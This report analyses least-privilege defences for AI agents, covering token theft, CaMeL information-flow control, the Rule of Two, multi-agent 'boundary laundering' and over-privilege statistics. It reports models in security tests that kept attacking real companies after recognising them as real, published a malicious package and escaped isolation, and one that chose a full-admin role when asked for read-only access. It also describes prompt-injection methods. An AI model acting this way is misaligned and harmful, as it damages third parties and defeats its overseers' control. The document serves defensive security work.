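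A sales chatbot might need to look up a visitor's company or record a new enquiry, but it has no obvious need to export thousands of support cases. But Larsen and colleagues don't state which permissions the tokens carried, and customers may have used Drift for different jobs, so it is unclear how far the permissions exceeded what the chatbot needed. Granting only the permissions needed for the task would probably have reduced the theft without preventing it, because if the chatbot can look up customers, a thief with its token can too. Limits on the types of record the token could access and the number of records per hour would have reduced the amount of data stolen and made it less useful.

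One part of the incident gives some direct support for this. The thieves also took tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically set up for Drift, not for other accounts at the same company. That limit still applied after the thieves had the tokens. The small number of victims may also reflect how few people used the email connection or what the thieves wanted.

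Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the earliest known theft. Google recommends limiting the length of Salesforce sessions so that a compromised one expires sooner. But Salesloft had to revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and a short session does little to stop a thief who has a working refresh token.

The theft also shows how one compromise can harm many companies at once. Customers with both cautious and careless security teams had trusted Salesloft with tokens, and the thieves exploited hundreds of these connections within about ten days. A customer couldn't do much about Salesloft's security, but it could have had some influence over what its own token permitted.

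### Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had caused harm. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

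In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where Claude then used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

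The models needed access only to the simulated machines but could reach the whole internet. Anthropic found that they had used an open path without breaking out of anything. Limiting the network to the simulated machines would have prevented all three incidents, which makes this the clearest of the four cases. But a network rule with the common exception for public package registries might still have let Mythos 5 publish its package.

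Anthropic thinks a different prompt might also have worked, since the models would probably have stayed off the internet if they had been told which systems were in scope. This may well be right, but the runs also show that the outcome would have depended heavily on the model. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison of the models.

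Anthropic and Irregular both believed their agents had only narrow permissions, whereas the people who set up Levi's workflow had chosen to grant extra access. A policy requiring least privilege would have helped Anthropic and Irregular only if somebody had also tested the connection from inside the environment.

Network restrictions can also fail when they are set up correctly. Anthropic contrasts its own incidents with one that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narrower permissions would have made no difference, because the flaw was in the software that enforced the isolation.

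### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Engineers had good evidence that narrower permissions limit damage long before AI agents existed. OpenSSH is a widely used program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Its server needs powerful permissions to check passwords and start a session for whichever user logs in. It also has to process complicated messages from strangers who haven't logged in. In early versions, a single process with those permissions did both jobs, so a bug in the code that read the messages could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

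In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split the server into two processes. The first reads the strangers' messages, runs under an account with almost no rights, and can access only an empty directory. For anything that requires more power, such as checking a password, it sends a request to the second process, the monitor, which has the powerful permissions but accepts only a short list of requests. After a successful login, the first process continues with the rights of the user who logged in.

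An attacker who takes over the first process before login gets very little access. They can still use the machine's processor and network connection, or look for a mistake in the monitor that would give them full control. But the monitor is much smaller than the whole server, so it is easier to check.

Provos and colleagues report that this design prevents attackers from gaining extra privileges through known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered after they had built it. Those later flaws make this stronger evidence than the four incidents, because the limits were already in place when the flaws came to light, whereas anyone can look back at an accident and describe a limit that would have stopped it. However, Provos and colleagues were evaluating their own design, and they studied only one program.

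The separation reduced the second number in the expected-loss calculation, which is what an attacker could gain from each error in the message-reading code. It did not make those errors less frequent.

OpenSSH was easier to restrict than most agents are, because its designers knew exactly what the server had to do before login and could list the few requests the monitor should accept. The invoice agent is fairly similar, because it does the same job every morning. An assistant that accepts any request from its user is much harder to restrict this way, because its list of permitted actions would have to change with every task.

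## Harm done with permissions the task does need

Suppose the invoice agent has only the four permissions in its narrow grant, and every check on them works. A supplier bills the company $4,800 for chairs it never delivered, and the company has an open purchase order for chairs at that price. The agent reads the invoice, finds the order and drafts the payment. The amount is under $5,000 and the supplier's account is on file, so the finance system accepts the draft. If the clerk releases the payment, the company loses $4,800.

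Removing permissions can't fix this, because the agent needs the same permission to draft a legitimate payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The company can instead add checks on the facts. The finance system could require a delivery record before it accepts a draft, and reject a second draft for the same invoice number. These checks would not stop a payment to a supplier who had bribed someone to sign for the chairs.

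A compromised agent can also do harm by leaving work undone, which limits on permissions can't prevent. For example, an instruction hidden in one supplier's invoice might cause the agent to ignore invoices from a competing supplier, and the company would then pay that supplier late.

The narrow grant still stops most thieves, because the agent can send money only to accounts on file. Information is harder to protect, because an agent can leak it by combining permissions that look harmless on their own.

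### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta mentioned earlier is one such combination, and a single task may need all three of its parts. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", defines them in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) as "access to your private data", "exposure to untrusted content" and some ability to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data". The GitHub agent in Levi's demonstration had all three.

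Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had found this kind of flaw, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel that let data out. But people who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them, and they may not notice every channel. For example, an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or by showing the user a link to click.

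Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- [A] it can "process untrustworthy inputs"
- [B] it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- [C] it can "change state or communicate externally"

If an agent needs all three without starting a new session with an empty context, Meta says it shouldn't run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

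Property [C] is broader than Willison's third part because it includes any change the agent makes, even one that sends nothing out. The invoice agent with its narrow permissions shows the difference.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' invoices | Untrusted content | [A] |
| Purchase orders and supplier records | Private data | [B] |
| Drafting a payment | Probably not an outward channel | [C], because it changes the finance system |
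| Result | Two of three | Three of three, so the agent needs supervision |

The invoice agent only narrowly avoids the trifecta. If the drafting tool accepts a free-text payment reference, that text will appear on the supplier's bank statement once the payment is released. A planted instruction could make the agent put a competitor's price in the reference. The company can prevent this by having the finance system generate the reference from the invoice number.

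The clerk's review of the drafts counts as the supervision that the Rule of Two requires, provided she compares them with the invoices. The company would break the rule if it let the agent release unreviewed payments overnight, however small each payment was.

The company could also remove one of the three properties. For an email agent, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, removing access to sensitive data, or allowing messages only to trusted recipients or after approval. The first option wouldn't help much with invoices, since a supplier on file sent the false bill for chairs. Splitting the job would be better. One agent could read each invoice and fill in the supplier number, order number and amount, while ordinary software finds the order and drafts the payment. The agent that reads invoices would then have no access to purchase orders.

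An agent can also switch properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access but no sensitive data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This order lets one agent do both parts of a task without being able to send out what it reads in the second.

Meta says its Rule of Two supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it, partly because the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but nobody has reported that an attacker's text was involved. The rule would therefore have allowed that agent.

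### CaMeL: controlling where data can go

CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three permissions but restricts how data moves between them. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) and notes that it builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023.

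The pattern uses two language models. The planner has access to the tools but receives only the user's request, while the reader processes untrusted material and has no tools. The planner can refer to the reader's answer by a name, such as "summary 1", without receiving its text. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't make the planner add a tool call.

However, the email can still change the answer. Suppose the clerk temporarily gives the invoice agent permission to send mail, and asks it to send supplier S-104 a copy of its purchase order, using the address on its latest invoice. In CaMeL, the planner writes the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

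```
invoice = read_latest_invoice("S-104")
address = ask_reader("Find the sender's email address", invoice)
order   = read_purchase_order("S-104")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=order)
```

An instruction planted in the invoice could make the model that reads it return a thief's address. With only the Dual LLM pattern as a defense, the program would send the purchase order to that address, even though the planner intended every step.

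CaMeL prevents this with a custom interpreter that runs the program one step at a time and attaches labels to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The invoice came from outside mail, so its label marks it as untrusted. The address inherits that label because the reader extracted it from the invoice. The purchase order came from the finance system, and its label might list the company's staff and S-104's registered address as permitted readers.

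Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. In this case, the policy checks whether the recipient may read the purchase order. The interpreter sends the email if the address is the one on file for S-104, but blocks the call or refers it to the clerk if the address belongs to a thief. Restricting where data can go in this way is called information-flow control.

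*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports this design with computer-checked proofs. In its example without labels, an injected instruction makes the reader quote private notes in a reply, which the program then sends. With labels, the interpreter never sends the reply. The proofs also show that an attacker who can see a refused request along with its inputs can learn about the notes from the refusal. Showing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing about them.

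### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL can enforce only the policies somebody writes for it, and a useful policy for the invoice agent is hard to write. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues bars any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It would stop a planted instruction from setting the amount, but it would also block the agent's main job, because the amounts come from suppliers' invoices. The company could exempt amounts that match an open purchase order, but then the false invoice for chairs would pass, because it matches one.

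Untrusted data can also influence a decision that the planner wrote into the program. The program might draft a payment if the invoice matches the order and alert the clerk if it doesn't. If the reader falsely reports a match, the program drafts the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. An attacker who can only choose between the planner's steps is much less dangerous than one who can add new steps, but the planner's steps may include the one the attacker wants.

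Branches in a program can also lead the interpreter to mislabel data. Suppose a program starts with a priority of "normal" and changes it to "urgent" if the invoice mentions a deadline. If it doesn't, the priority stays "normal". The planner wrote that word, so the interpreter may label it as trusted even though the supplier's text determined the outcome. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies of this kind. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL mathematically and shows what correct labels should guarantee: a change to untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted.

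*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three further gaps. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, though it might contain text pasted from a stranger. An attacker may be able to manipulate the output, so the clerk could read a false summary even if no forbidden call is made. Finally, the time a program takes to run can reveal something about the secret values it handles.

Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a task can stop halfway through. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "never draft a payment before finding a matching order". If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can rewrite the program. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

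### CaMeL's results and its cost

Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues saying that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. The 2025 survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

Later tests of CaMeL found similar security but a much larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw, the paper's own system, each completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues put CaMeL in every agent of a multi-agent system and gave the system 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points with the two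 strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers set up the tests. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it, so the planner needs a description of the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions to every tool, as the original evaluation had done, and found them necessary for reasonable results. A company would have to add them to its own tools.

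The main cause of failure is that the planner commits to a program without information about what the agent will find, and better descriptions don't change that. An ordinary agent that discovers a missing file can look elsewhere, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already covers that case. Alice's to-do list from *Progent* is an extreme case because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in an email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

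The loss is smaller with stronger models, which suggests that it will shrink as planners get better at anticipating problems. People will still have to write and maintain the policies, a requirement that Debenedetti and colleagues list as a limitation.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

A company might spread permissions over several agents to avoid dangerous combinations. Guidance from AWS and SANS, as reported by Help Net Security, advises keeping any one component from holding all three parts of the trifecta. This works only if the components can't steer each other.

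Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL kept this text away from the planners of the first two agents. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the instruction and added a step to email the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

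They also prove that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another, which most useful systems allow.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One carries instructions, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data with its labels attached, and the receiving planner can refer to the data but can't read it.

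Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the systems on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, running 949 attacks on each model in each setup. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
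| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. On the equipment tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point with the two strongest models.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the best models no longer need such defences, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model and a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any policies on data flow, so the zeros in the last column show only that attackers couldn't add tool calls. Attackers may still have been able to change the data in the calls the agents made.

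### Authority that nobody granted

Agents can also combine their permissions without passing along a planted instruction. Suppose the company adds a release agent that reads the invoice agent's notes and releases payments marked as matched. The invoice agent can now trigger a payment by writing "matched" in its notes, even though the company never gave it permission to release payments.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, by Christophe Parisel, offers a way to look for such arrangements in advance. One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel then calculates each agent's "effective autonomy". If A(U) is the set of actions assigned to agent U, its effective autonomy is:

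E(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ A(V₂) ∪ …

where V₁, V₂ and so on are all the agents that U can influence, directly or through others. For the invoice agent, this set includes the release agent's power to release payments.

The analysis flags three arrangements. In the first, an agent can influence whoever approves its access. In the second, an agent approves access for another agent that it can also influence. In the third, a chain of influence connects areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as payments and production software. In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes evidence to a queue, and a second agent reads it and makes a decision that controls a release to the first agent. Each agent stays within its individual limits, but the analysis flags them as a pair.

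To avoid flagging every link, Parisel counts only those above a threshold, based on how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure. The distance between two resources is:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here, D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and F is a sensitivity weight from 1 to 2. In the worked example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1, so the distance between sensitive resources in the two departments is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Parisel sets the threshold at that value.

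This measure would miss the invoice fraud. If the invoice and release agents worked only with resources in Finance, which is at depth 2, the distance between those resources would be at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06, too small for the link to count. Payment fraud often happens within a single department, so a company using this method should lower the threshold or check every chain that ends in an approval. Parisel also acknowledges that the measure ignores what an action does, so reading a record and deleting it are zero distance apart.

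The analysis can also overstate what an agent is able to do. It assumes that an agent gains all the powers of any agent it can influence, but a release agent that checked the purchase order itself would be much harder to fool. Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements that need review, and it doesn't prove that anyone could exploit them.

### Shells and browsers

Most of these controls depend on each tool doing one known thing. A rule can check a call that sends email, for example, because the call includes the recipient. Shell commands are harder to check, as explained earlier, and browsers can be harder still. Foerster and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls a computer by clicking at a position on the screen. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen, so a policy that receives only the click's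 two coordinates has no useful information to check.

An agent can also send data out through its browser when it has no other way to do so. Willison describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in 2025 on Google's coding tool Antigravity. Instructions in tiny print on a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

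Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use a screen. Before the agent looks at anything, the planner writes a program that covers many possible situations, such as a pop-up appearing. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. With five attempts at each task, the system retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts but only 31 on the first. Planted instructions couldn't add actions to the program, but misleading content on the screen could still steer the agent between planned steps. Foerster and colleagues tried extra checks, but they didn't reliably prevent this.

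Restricting a general tool's environment is often easier than restricting what the tool does. Meta recommends running a research agent's browser in a sandbox without saved logins, so that a misled agent has little to steal. For a travel assistant that holds private data, Meta would allow only web addresses that come from trusted sources and forbid any that the agent constructs. The agent then cannot hide stolen data in an address, but it also cannot fill in many ordinary search forms. When a task needs only one function, the kind of narrow tool OWASP recommends avoids most of these problems.

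### Matching controls to the gaps

A capable agent may also find flaws in the limits themselves, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Companies therefore need controls for each of the gaps above, and some that still help after a limit has failed.

| Gap | Additional control |
|---|---|
| A false payment within the limits | Checks against delivery records and earlier payments, and review by a person |
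| Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel in one agent | Removing one of the three, or labelling data and checking where it goes |
| Untrusted data choosing between planned steps | Independent confirmation of the fact that triggers a consequential step |
| Agents that influence each other | Separate channels for instructions and data, and a review of every chain that ends in an approval |
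| Shells and browsers | Disposable environments without saved logins, restricted destinations, and narrow tools where possible |
| A flaw in the boundary | Automatic suspension, and backups beyond the agent's reach |

The AWS and SANS guidance recommends sending high-impact actions to a person however confident the model is, and letting low-impact ones run unattended if confidence is high. It also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for anyone to confirm the problem. For the invoice agent, the threshold might be 20 drafts in a morning. That would stop a sudden run of false payments but not a single one for $4,800.

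The guidance also calls for backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. These backups are especially valuable for agents whose work includes deleting things, because the company can't remove that permission. Such storage would have protected PocketOS's latest backups.

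## Why agents are usually given more access than they need

Nobody has measured how much access working agents have beyond what their tasks need. A researcher would have to know what each agent is allowed to do and what each task requires, and even users are often unsure what their tasks require. Researchers have instead counted permissions that look too broad for almost any single task. Their figures range from a few percent of projects to almost a quarter of users, and possibly nearly half of users, partly because the studies cover different people and permissions.

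### How common over-privilege is

Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running most commands, but users could add rules that let it run certain commands without asking. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 settings files containing such rules from public GitHub repositories.

| Command that Claude Code could run without asking | Share of files |
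|---|---|
| find (search for files) | 29.0% |
| rm (delete files) | 22.2% |
| curl (exchange data with any web address) | 21.3% |
| git push (send code to a shared repository) | 19.7% |
| python (run any Python program) | 14.5% |
| bash (run any command) | 2.6% |

A coding agent sometimes needs to delete a file or run a program, but these rules cover every file the account can delete and every program it can run. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything.

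UpGuard has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it sampled only people who published a file that developers normally keep private. The figure for `find` also looks less serious than UpGuard suggests. UpGuard considers `find` dangerous because it can run other commands, but Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scanning the Harness* that Claude Code's documentation excludes that use from automatic approval.

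Kapner and colleagues at the software company Red Hat found much lower rates. They examined 2,660 public repositories with agent configurations and found broad permission to run code in 2.5% of them, or 12.6% of those with the relevant kind of settings. They didn't count rules for deleting files or pushing code. Their search also favoured projects that advertise or distribute agent tools, whose owners may tidy their settings before publishing.

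The best figures, which cover users in general, come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% had rules allowing any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Even if they cover only users with rules, almost a quarter of active users had given the agent nearly unrestricted use of the shell. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to promote a replacement for the prompts, and they don't show how many agents were running in a sandbox, where a broad rule does less harm.

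Some tool servers don't check who is calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. This isn't the same as over-privilege, since a public weather service may not need a login. But *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 687 tools across a pool of 640 servers that could run shell commands and required no credentials. *SkillScope* found a similar problem in agent add-ons, classing nearly 10% of skills as over-privileged.

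### Broad access makes a general agent useful

People want a general agent because they don't have to decide beforehand everything it will do. But this also makes it hard to list in advance the permissions it will need. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) makes this argument about MCP applications, which connect agents to a computer's resources for whatever purpose comes up.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that has to summarise the issues in one repository, then fix a failing build, then perhaps work in another repository. A token that could only read the first repository would have prevented a known attack, but it would have been useless for fixing the build. A developer who had to create a new token for every request might reasonably decide the agent wasn't worth the trouble.

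Narrow access causes the most trouble when an agent works alone for a long time. Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. An agent that lacks a permission it needs at two in the morning may waste the rest of the night. Sandboxes don't solve this problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

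Some legitimate tasks also require a dangerous combination of permissions. A developer might want an agent to read suggestions from strangers and then move private code into a public repository. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed limits would block this unless the owner grants an exception.

The benefit of wider access is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But this figure reflects fewer interruptions more than wider access, and the people who adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

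This is the strongest justification for broad access, and it shows that one small, fixed set of permissions can't suit every agent. It is less convincing against permissions that change with the work. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a few permissions and borrow others from a wider set that its owner has approved. Each borrowed permission expires and uses up part of a budget. More powerful permissions use more of it, and the agent can see how much each one uses when it plans.

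In a worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build. It first borrows permission to read the code, and six minutes later permission to change it. It returns both after another six minutes and has used 93 units of its budget. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240 units and left the agent able to change code for more than three times as long. The agent can borrow access to any of 50 repositories, so it remains flexible without having access to all of them at once.

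Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they say nobody knows whether models would respond sensibly to the prices. Until a system like this works reliably, a company with a truly general agent has a good reason to accept some excess access. The invoice agent does the same job every morning, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

### Borrowed logins and coarse permissions

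Letting an agent use a person's login is often the quickest way to set it up. A co-founder of JumpCloud, which sells identity management software, writes in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* that agents may inherit their creator's permissions and stay active after that person changes jobs. Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta, which sells data access controls, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that excessive permissions are "not uncommon", especially when agents use their users' credentials. Neither gives a count of such agents.

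One advantage of a borrowed login is that the agent can't do anything its user couldn't. But it can still give the agent more access than it needs. The clerk's login, for example, permits ten operations that the invoice agent never uses. Agents get this unneeded access because reusing an existing login is convenient. Scott argues that agents deserve less trust than the people they work for, because an agent may do a task in ways that nobody expected when granting the permissions.

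Sometimes a company tries to give an agent less access but can't, because the software doesn't offer narrow enough permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that fine-grained permissions remain uncommon in agent software. One system, IronClaw, has only four permissions for its sandboxed tools. PocketOS may have faced the same problem with Railway's tokens, although the two companies disagree about what permissions were available.

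Software can also nudge users towards broad rules. According to UpGuard, when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule so that it needn't ask again. The rule has to cover commands that are similar but not identical, so it may let the agent run any Python script, or download from any address when the user had approved only three particular downloads.

A company can't grant a narrower permission than its supplier offers, so coarse permissions are a reasonable excuse if the company has no other way to limit an agent's access. Often, though, it could restrict the agent with a proxy or a sandbox. The excuse is much weaker for the supplier. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub already issues registered applications tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

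### Refusals cost time now, while the risk comes later

A developer describes a typical frustration in *Stop asking me* (2026). During a production release, Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could read a log, although the developer had already approved this several times in the same session. The post now recommends allowing every shell command except those on a list of forbidden ones, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

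This is only one person's account, but it illustrates an incentive that most developers face. When a limit blocks a harmless action, it interrupts their work immediately, and they know which setting caused it. When a limit prevents an accident, they may never find out. Developers who judge the settings by experience will therefore tend to loosen them, even if one serious accident would do more harm than all the interruptions.

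Much of the harm may also fall on people other than the agent's user. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, car rental businesses had to deal with customers whose bookings had vanished. UpGuard warns that an attacker who controls an agent with permission to push code could add malicious code to other projects the user contributes to, and through them reach more developers.

The same conflict can arise within a company. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose engineers hated approving prompts, but skipping the prompts was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Each side had good reasons, but only the engineers felt the interruptions every day.

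None of this justifies treating least privilege as optional. A developer may reasonably accept the risk of excess access in a personal project that contains nothing valuable, but a customer whose data is at stake hasn't agreed to that risk and gains little when the developer saves a few clicks.

### Pilots that keep their first credentials

Microsoft warns that the fastest way to create long-term risk is to give an agent an administrator's role to get a pilot working and never narrow it afterward. In a slower case it describes, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, then asks it to fix the problems it finds. The agent now needs permission to make changes, so the team grants broader access than it intended and moves on.

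The original credential may then survive for years. JumpCloud's co-founder writes that by the time an auditor asks about it, the business may depend on the agent's work. Removing a permission could break something, and the person who knew why the agent had it may have left. Tool servers can also accumulate permissions. According to *MCP-38* (2026), new features bring new scopes, but nobody removes them when the features disappear.

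These accounts describe how the problem develops but don't measure how often it happens. JumpCloud's survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and America offers some indirect evidence. Only 21% of organisations had controls for managing "non-human identities", a category that includes agents, and the share requiring human review before high-risk AI actions had fallen from 40% to 25% in six months. However, JumpCloud sells such controls, and its survey records what managers believe about their systems, which may be inaccurate.

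A company can justify giving an agent broad access during a short pilot that uses test data, because one purpose of a pilot is to learn what the agent needs. That reason no longer applies when the agent goes into production. By then the company has a record of which permissions the agent used, so this is one of the easier times to narrow its access.

### Trust in the model

Some teams skip hard limits because they expect the agent to act safely. Microsoft calls this a mistake, but it's more understandable now than it was with older models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test several models on 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. With permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19.03% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

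However, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted them to the newer models might do better. The test also covered only attacks, and a model can exceed its instructions without being attacked. In an example from inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped this mistake, which would otherwise have created an over-privileged account.

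A very reliable model is a good reason to trust an agent with a more sensitive task, but not to grant permissions the task doesn't need, because those add risk without helping with the work. The risk may be small with a good model, but the company still has to weigh it against the trouble of removing the permissions, which is usually the only reason to keep them.

### Approval prompts as a substitute

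Many companies give an agent broad access and rely on a person to approve its actions. Anthropic reported in an August 2026 post that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most of those requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they think critically when they have something substantial to read.

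Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced an approval prompt for an ordinary command with one for a clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

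The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, developers would have to be far more careful than the testers for human approval to look dependable.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A developer who reads every changed line can miss a command that sends a password elsewhere, because the command doesn't change the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts,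 but the survey can't establish the cause, and its volunteers weren't a representative sample.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear (a few reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

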